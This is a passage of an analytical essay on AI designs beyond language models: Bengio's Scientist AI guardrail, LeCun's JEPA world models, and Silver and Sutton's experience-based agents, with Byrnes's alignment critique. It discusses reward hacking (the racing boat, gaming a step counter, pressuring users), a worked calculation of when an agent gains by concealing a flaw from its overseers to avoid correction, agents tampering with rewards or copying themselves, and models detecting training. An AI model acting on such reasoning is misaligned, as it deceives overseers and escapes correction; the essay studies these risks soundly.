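Nobody can average over every possible theory, so the inference machine would learn to approximate the result from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. Its rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, which can learn from games generated with those rules. They hope Scientist AI would likewise need less real data than a language model. But programmers gave the Go systems the rules, and this approach has generally done worse when a system had to learn the rules itself. Researchers have tried the proposed inference methods only on short theories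 in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised design in which one network, the Predictor, estimates probabilities and another, the Explainer, suggests statements that might help to answer a question. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can judge the Explainer's statements and average over them. The two answers should agree because otherwise, as *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out, the result depends on how someone breaks down the question. If the Predictor's direct answer about the folder were 10%, training would penalise the gap between that and the averaged answer of 30%.

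Overseers can check the Explainer's statements and ask for more detail about any step. The direct answers would still come from an opaque network. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expected these answers to often be more precise but generally uninterpretable.

### What people say and what is true

A language model can learn to continue the sentence "this product is safe" without working out whether it is true. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a particular source made the claim on a particular date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements would count as facts, so the Predictor would have to estimate whether the claim is true.

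For example, suppose the Predictor initially gives the product a 50% chance of being safe. If the manufacturer would call it safe 90% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't, the manufacturer's statement raises the chance to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If an independent laboratory would call it safe 90% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it isn't, the laboratory's statement alone would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

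This treatment should reduce the system's tendency to imitate and flatter. It may also help against malicious web pages, because the system processes a line such as "ignore previous instructions" as part of the page's content rather than as a command.

Most text records what people said, so the Predictor would rarely see a disputed claim directly confirmed. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will usually be the most compact explanation of many people's statements. This assumption is plausible for statements about the boiling point of water, but less plausible when everybody has copied the same mistake from one textbook. Their 2026 paper specifies what the conversion software must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

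### Why no goals should form

Even a system that only makes predictions could learn to influence the world if its training rewarded it for the results. Suppose depositors at a troubled bank are watching forecasts of a bank run. A forecast of 30% keeps them calm enough that the chance of a run is 30%, while a forecast of 90% causes enough panic to make it 90%. Both forecasts match the true chance, but the average log loss is 0.61 for the first and 0.33 for the second, because the outcome is more predictable when a run is nearly certain. If developers chose between predictors by their loss after release, they would favour the one that causes panic.

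Scientist AI's designers therefore want its training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of its answers never influence which network training produces. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and developers use only those records to choose between versions. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out. The training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior, so a perfectly trained Predictor would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.

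Real training never reaches the best solution. The 2026 paper therefore sets a limit on the chance of getting a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much harm even behind a guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when untrained networks are grouped by their loss. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

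The paper argues that R should be tiny because the harms it considers would take many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

The paper describes its assumption that mistakes are independent as only illustrative, but that assumption accounts for nearly all of the reassurance. Mistakes can share a cause, as in emergent misalignment, and a similar fault could make a Predictor underestimate harm everywhere. If one in a thousand predictors with similar loss had this fault, R would be at least one in a thousand, however many users the harm involved. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Tests could show that R is too large, but the paper acknowledges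 that tests alone couldn't certify that it is small.

They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it never expresses in its explanations. They reply that a hidden plan would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, so the argument again depends on R.

### Blocking an agent's action

LawZero intends to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance of harm, and a program blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the guardrail would stop the agent from deleting the folder, while a system that relied on a single explanation would allow the deletion. But deleting the folder would have been harmless about 70% of the time, and such unnecessary stops are part of the alignment tax.

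For its own answers, the 2026 design measures how much releasing one would raise the risk compared with withholding it:

Δ = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Here p is the probability of harm if the system releases the answer, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. The program withholds the answer when Δ reaches the threshold. Raising a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 gives a Δ of 2.3, and so does raising it from 1% to about 9%. A threshold of 2 would block both answers, even though the second adds far more risk. Designers may therefore need different thresholds for different kinds of harm.

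The comparison assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true of a system that controls a ventilator. Small risks also add up. If 1,000 actions each carry an independent 0.01% chance of disaster, the total chance is 9.5%. The 2026 paper sets a separate limit for the whole deployment, but leaves the designers of each system to show that limits on single answers will keep the total risk below that limit.

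A guardrail also has to understand what the agent is doing. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said it must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. A guardrail that judges plans in ordinary life would probably need a frontier model's knowledge, unlike a proof checker, which can be small because someone else supplies the formal proof.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of Scientist AI at scale.

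The main 2026 paper is theoretical, with no experiments. The one experimental study on LawZero's research page tests ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal numbers at one sentence, by blanking some out or adding random noise, and asked the model which sentence it was. The models answered easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out numbers this way during training, so a model might detect that it is in training and behave differently. The result matters for safety tests of language models but is not evidence that Scientist AI would work.

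Another paper, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), tested whether existing models can do the necessary reasoning. It found that language models break the rules of Bayesian updating when they answer without reasoning first, but modern reasoning models calculate the posterior exactly when the problem determines it and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. Such a model could presumably calculate the 30% from the folder table. Thinking of the three explanations and judging how likely they are is harder, and correct arithmetic doesn't make a model honest. Still, the result weakens one reason for inventing a new kind of training.

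### A new objective at the same scale

The short-term and long-term plans for Scientist AI differ in whether they offer an alternative to large-scale pretraining. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to build a guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. The guardrail would still be a pretrained language model, put to a new use, and might inherit the human-like goals they want to avoid.

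The 2026 paper's long-term plan is to train the Predictor from scratch rather than from a pretrained language model, although it suggests that experiments starting from one could provide evidence about the method. The full version would replace next-token prediction and change the form of the data, but Bengio and colleagues expect it to use the same network designs, source data and amount of compute as language models. Scientist AI would therefore change the training objective but still rely on training one large network on broad data.

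Developers could keep their chips, and converting the text need not be expensive. If an 8-billion-parameter language model processed 15 trillion tokens and generated about as many, it would perform roughly 2 × (8 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That would cost about $700,000 at the rental price used earlier, if the chips were as busy as in training. Testing whether the new objective works at scale would cost more, since it has no scaling law to guide investors. LawZero can afford serious trials, but probably not repeated attempts to match the largest companies.

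### Objections and replies

Scientist AI's design might keep it from developing goals of its own, but anyone with access to an accurate predictor can build an agent around it and give that agent harmful goals. A short program can query the predictor for the action that would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next query, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous requests, and they also call for security measures and laws. But someone who stole the weights could run the system without the second copy.

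The bank example raises another problem, because both forecasts come true if someone publishes them. A forecast q is self-consistent when

q = P(run | someone publishes q)

and this holds for 30% and for 90%. Scientist AI would treat publication as an action whose effects the Predictor can estimate. The program around it would then choose a forecast by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) also locates the choice in this outer program, outside the Predictor. That is better than leaving it to a network's weights, but publishing the calmer forecast still influences depositors, so whoever writes the rules has real power. The 2025 paper suggests predicting what would happen if Scientist AI had no effect on the world. This avoids the choice, but the forecast may turn out wrong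 once people read it.

Harm is also hard to define. LawZero's approach describes it in ordinary language and averages over the possible meanings. Suppose a company forbids "damage to customers' data", and the Predictor assigns a 30% probability that this includes leaking the data. An action that is certain to leak the data then has at least a 30% chance of counting as harm, and the guardrail would probably block it. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself. They say a weaker definition is enough for them because the Predictor isn't trained to satisfy it. But the agent whose actions the guardrail checks might be. If developers reward the agent whenever the guardrail allows its actions, it could learn to find gaps in the definition, so they should keep the guardrail's decisions out of the agent's training.

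Companies may still prefer agents, for the economic reasons Gwern gave. Bengio and colleagues reply that an outer program could search databases, run software or choose experiments while the Predictor stays free of goals. But their safety argument doesn't cover agents built this way.

A guardrail has better commercial prospects because companies could add it to the agents they already sell. It would have to compete with automatic reviewers like OpenAI's. A Predictor trained from scratch might share fewer of an agent's blind spots than a reviewer made from a language model similar to the agent's. LawZero could test this by running the Predictor and the reviewer on the same proposed actions, setting their thresholds to give equal numbers of false alarms, and counting the harmful actions each misses.

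## World models and learning from experience

LawZero hopes to build a predictor with no goals. Yann LeCun and David Silver want to build capable agents whose goals people set explicitly. LeCun's agents would learn from video how the world works, then choose the actions that best meet those goals. Silver's would learn by trial and error to earn rewards. Each man has raised over $1 billion for a company. Their agents might lack reasoning written in words and values learned from human writing, both of which help people oversee language models.

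### Predicting a summary of the scene

LeCun argues that language models handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He thinks a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online.

Video is hard to predict in full detail, though. A network that has to predict every pixel of a windy garden devotes much of its capacity to individual leaves, whose movements are unpredictable. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a compressed description of the scene, which can omit the leaves.

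Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied this design to video at Meta, where LeCun then worked. The training program cuts a video into small blocks and hides some of them. An encoder network turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers called representations, and a predictor network uses these to guess the representations of the hidden blocks. The loss is

loss = |P(E(x)) − Ē(y)|

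Here x is the visible part of the video, y is the whole video, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars mean adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and target representations, counting only the hidden blocks. The targets come from Ē, a slowly changing copy of the encoder. If the encoder produced its own targets and training could adjust them freely, training could bring the loss to zero by making the encoder give every video the same representation.

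The team trained encoders with up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of video. A larger network, more videos, longer training and higher resolution together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%. The encoder and predictor are both transformers. JEPA therefore replaces next-token prediction but keeps large-scale pretraining.

### Moving a robot arm

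A model that only fills in missing video can't choose actions, so the team trained a second predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. This predictor learned how the scene's representation changes after each movement. The recordings had no labels for the task or for success.

To set a goal, someone gives the robot a photograph of the desired result. The cost of a series of movements a₁ to a_T is

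C(a₁, …, a_T) = |P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal|

where s is the arm's position, z represents the current view and z_goal represents the photograph. Suppose a representation had only three numbers and the goal was (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). If moving left would lead to (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), its cost is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. If moving right would lead to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), its cost is 0.2, so the arm moves right. It then looks again and makes a new plan. In the experiments, the planner tried 800 possible movements in each of ten rounds, drawing each new round from around the best of the previous one. This took 16 seconds per movement on a gaming graphics card.

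Assran and colleagues tested the system ten times on each task in each of two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
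| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better than Octo on almost every task, although Octo had learned from over a million recorded sequences and V-JEPA 2's second predictor from about 23,000. The individual percentages are rough. For instance, the arm had a higher success rate at placing the box than at grasping it in a separate test, even though placing it requires grasping it first.

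The team also tried planning with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video. Cosmos needed four minutes per movement and never managed to pick up and place an object. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel is a poor way to plan, at least with the computers the team used.

V-JEPA 2 needed a lot of help from people. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final result, and they tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. A pick-and-place attempt allowed 18 movements, so with only ten choices for each, there would be 10^18 sequences.

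LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has shown little publicly since then. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May papers from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but found current models brittle. In September, Michael Rabbat, an AMI vice-president who had worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that world-model companies keep quiet so that competitors can't copy their plans. Whatever the reason, outsiders have no evidence that AMI has overcome V-JEPA 2's limits.

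Other world-model companies disagree with LeCun about what to predict. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer that is pretrained on text, images, video and 3D data, generates the images themselves, and improves with more compute. If this approach prevails, world models will extend large-scale pretraining to new data instead of replacing it.

### From self-play to the real world

Silver's main precedent is AlphaZero, which his team at DeepMind built in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. A network looks at a position and outputs a probability p for each move, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then explores promising moves and replies, which gives a better set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays against itself, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce a loss whose main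 part is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) × ln p(m)

Here z is the actual result and the sum covers every legal move m. If the network's estimate was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term trains the network to rate highly the moves the search rated highly. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, without seeing any human games. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) credits it with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go, but acknowledges that such systems never moved from simulations to open-ended problems. A chess program can learn from millions of games because it has a perfect simulator and the rules determine who won. A company trying to improve its customer service has no such simulator, and no fixed rules for judging whether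 it succeeded.

Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn continuously over months or years from "grounded" rewards, which come from the effects of the agents' actions. A person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe on paper gives a prejudgment. An agent that learns only from prejudgments can't discover recipes that are better than the expert realises. Other grounded signals include exam results, the strength of a new material and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

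Their best recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated another 100 million by working with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof had a perfect checker, and it started with human data.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build AI without using any human data. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company hired three people who had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. Ineffable has no product and has not yet shown that its approach works outside games and other checkable tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton started his own laboratory in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time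 on about 20 watts.

### The gap on open-ended tasks

Both programmes are far behind scaled general models. Today's leading language models finish software tasks that take a person about a week, and can switch from programming to law or biology without retraining. V-JEPA 2 can put a cup in a chosen place if somebody photographs the stages in between, and AlphaZero plays board games. Neither AMI nor Ineffable has shown a system that can carry out an arbitrary written request.

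LeCun could fairly object that written tasks favour systems trained on text. V-JEPA 2 is better judged on physical tasks, where it did well against two other models. It also predicted people's actions in cooking videos. One second before an action began, its five best guesses included the right one about 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the best earlier system, which was built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. But to get V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos, the team had to connect it to a language model.

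Silver and Sutton argued that agents trained on human data can't go beyond human knowledge. Since then, people have used language models to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. These models learn from both human text and checked results, so their success supports the case for learning from experience but weakens the case for giving up human data. Incumbents can adopt much of Silver and Sutton's approach while still training on human data.

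Switching would require little new hardware. Ineffable will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs through Google Cloud (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest encoder entirely at full resolution would take about 60 GPU-years. They cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about 7 GPU-years, by using shorter, lower-resolution clips for most of the training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $125,000. Sutton's target of 20 watts could be harder to meet with existing chips, since one Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts.

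Gathering real-world experience is the larger obstacle. If each of AlphaProof's 100 million proofs had instead been an hour-long experiment, one agent would have needed over 11,000 years. Ten thousand agents working in parallel could finish in a little over a year, but they would need 10,000 laboratories or kitchens. More investment could improve simulators and learning methods, but it can't eliminate the time taken by physical processes such as baking a cake. Past neglect is also a weak explanation for the gap in reinforcement learning, because DeepMind made the field a priority for years before language models became dominant.

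### What the racing boat optimised

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how to align AI that learns the way the brain does, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will probably rely on reinforcement learning. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would give such a system the intended motives. He made the same objection to LeCun's 2022 plan for autonomous AI.

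OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which circled for points instead of finishing the race, shows the difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course has 30 targets worth 100 points each and takes three minutes to complete. The boat earns 3,000 points if it hits every target and finishes. If it instead circles three reappearing targets every six seconds, it earns 300 points per circle, or 9,000 points in three minutes.

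A bonus of 7,000 for finishing would make the race worth 10,000 points. That works only if the race has a time limit, because otherwise the boat can circle for another minute, earn 3,000 more, and still collect the bonus later. The designers could replace the targets with checkpoints that each give points only once and must be passed in order. The boat might then ram its competitors, so the designers would also need a penalty for collisions.

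LeCun says that people can give JEPA-based systems goals, and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", as VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him. His approach, often called objective-driven AI, would add hard-wired guardrail costs to the cost of the task:

total cost = distance from the goal + w × guardrail cost

For the boat, the first term could be the distance left to the finish line at the end of the plan, and the second the number of collisions. Going straight through another boat finishes the race with one collision, for a total of w. Going around it leaves a distance of 2, and staying at the start leaves a distance of 10. If w is 1, the boat rams the other boat. If w is 5, it goes around. But if the way around is blocked, a w of 5 gives ramming a lower total than waiting, so the designers would need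 a w above 10. They have to get such trade-offs right in situations they haven't thought of, and for harms that are much harder to count than collisions.

LeCun is right that separating the cost function from the world model helps, because people can read the cost function and change it without retraining the model. But the guarantee covers only the cost function as written, which may differ from what its designers intended, as the racing agent's specified objective did.

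The guardrail also depends on the world model. Assran and colleagues note that their system is limited by what its representations contain. If the encoder discards a detail, such as a small crack in a glass, no cost calculated from the representation can reflect it. Searching through many plans makes errors worse. Suppose 800 plans all have a true cost of 1.0, and the model's estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated cost of about 0.68, although it is no better than the rest. In the same way, a planner will tend to choose actions whose danger the model underestimates.

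V-JEPA 2 had no guardrail costs, so it doesn't test LeCun's safety claim. The team did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, because the model had seen few larger ones. In the timed comparison with Cosmos, V-JEPA 2 planned only one movement ahead, so it could not make an elaborate harmful plan. AMI wants its systems to plan over long periods, which would remove that protection.

### Correcting the reward

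Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine grounded signals into a reward according to what the user wants, so that designers don't have to write a perfect reward in advance. For the request "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would report how satisfied they were, and the network would change how it weighed the signals. A little human feedback would then be enough to guide a lot of independent learning.

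Byrnes replies that a capable agent could exploit each of those signals. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into reporting it. Adjusting the weight on each signal doesn't help if every available combination rewards some dangerous behaviour.

Silver and Sutton say an agent could notice that it was causing distress and change course before doing serious damage. But an agent can notice distress without wanting to prevent it. Byrnes points out that hunters use their understanding of animals to kill them. Whether an agent acts on people's distress depends on its reward, which the designers don't know how to write.

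Developers already correct rewards by watching what an agent does, switching it off and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing profitable systems, until agents can plan around it. Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it is left unchanged, but only 20 if its programmers discover a flaw and change the agent. Concealing the flaw always works but loses the agent 10 points. If the agent acts openly and the chance of discovery is p, it expects 100 − 80p points. If it conceals the flaw, it gets 90, so concealment is the better choice once p exceeds 12.5%. More careful inspection raises p, which makes concealment more attractive unless the inspection also makes concealment harder. The racing boat couldn't make this calculation, so its designers could simply fix the game.

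Even a well-chosen reward might not produce the intended goal. Agents of this kind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, as AlphaZero does with v, and the estimate may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would feel good. Some people with alcoholism deliberately change what their brains will reward by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. An AI agent might likewise interfere with its reward to protect its existing goals. Training would correct the estimate only after the agent had acted on it, which is too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer.

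Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger. Other DeepMind researchers have studied a method called MONA, which aims to stop agents from following long-term strategies that people don't understand. But Silver and Sutton want agents to discover such strategies, so using MONA would impose a substantial alignment tax by giving up much of what makes their programme attractive.

They also expect physical experiments to slow AI's self-improvement, because a drug trial can't finish overnight. But an agent that improves software can test its work in seconds. They accept that learning from experience raises some safety risks and that adjustable rewards don't guarantee alignment. Silver has said he doesn't claim to have the answers.

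Byrnes makes a good case that nobody has a reward we could trust in a very capable agent. His stronger claim, that such an agent would almost certainly be callous and deceptive unless someone invents a new method, is harder to assess because no agent that capable exists to test. He relies instead on reasoning about algorithms and comparisons with people. One commenter on his essay suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to make agents extremely capable. If so, commercial pressure would help with safety, but it might not prevent agents that behave well only while people are checking, since these could still be very useful to their owners.

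### Without words or human examples

Byrnes thinks language models are safer in one important respect, because pretraining turns what a network observes into what it does. If people in its training text usually answer politely, a model that predicts the text will also tend to answer politely. An agent that learns from rewards instead treats what it observes as information. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it gets no reason to respect the queue when pushing in would work better.

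People do acquire such reasons, which suggests that a suitable reward exists. Byrnes is trying to work out how the human brain produces kindness and respect for norms. He suspects that part of the brain's reward depends on what a person is thinking, not only on what happens. An artificial version might need interpretability tools that read an agent's plans during training and use them to calculate the agent's reward. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he adds that designers have to write rewards in code, whereas people can instruct a language model in ordinary language and rely on its understanding of what they mean.

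Training without human text would at least keep models from imitating people's drive to preserve themselves, which worries Bengio. But the concealment example shows that an agent can have a reason to resist being changed even if it has never imitated anyone.

The loss of readable reasoning is more certain. V-JEPA 2 represents each video frame with 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers. An overseer can read the planned movements and their total score, but not the predicted scene directly. For a robot arm, the movements may be enough. If a similar system managed a hospital, an overseer would also want to know what it predicted would happen to the patients.

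Silver and Sutton think human language is unlikely to be the most efficient way to reason, and they want agents to discover other ways. They admit that this may make agents harder to interpret, and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They don't insist on abandoning language, so an agent could still use a language model to propose actions or judge their likely effects, which would keep some of its reasoning in words.

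Researchers could test how much human text helps by training two agents in the same simulated workplace with the same flawed reward. One would start from a pretrained language model and the other from scratch. Once the agents were equally skilled, the researchers would count how often each exploits the flaw and how often a monitor catches the exploit before it happens.
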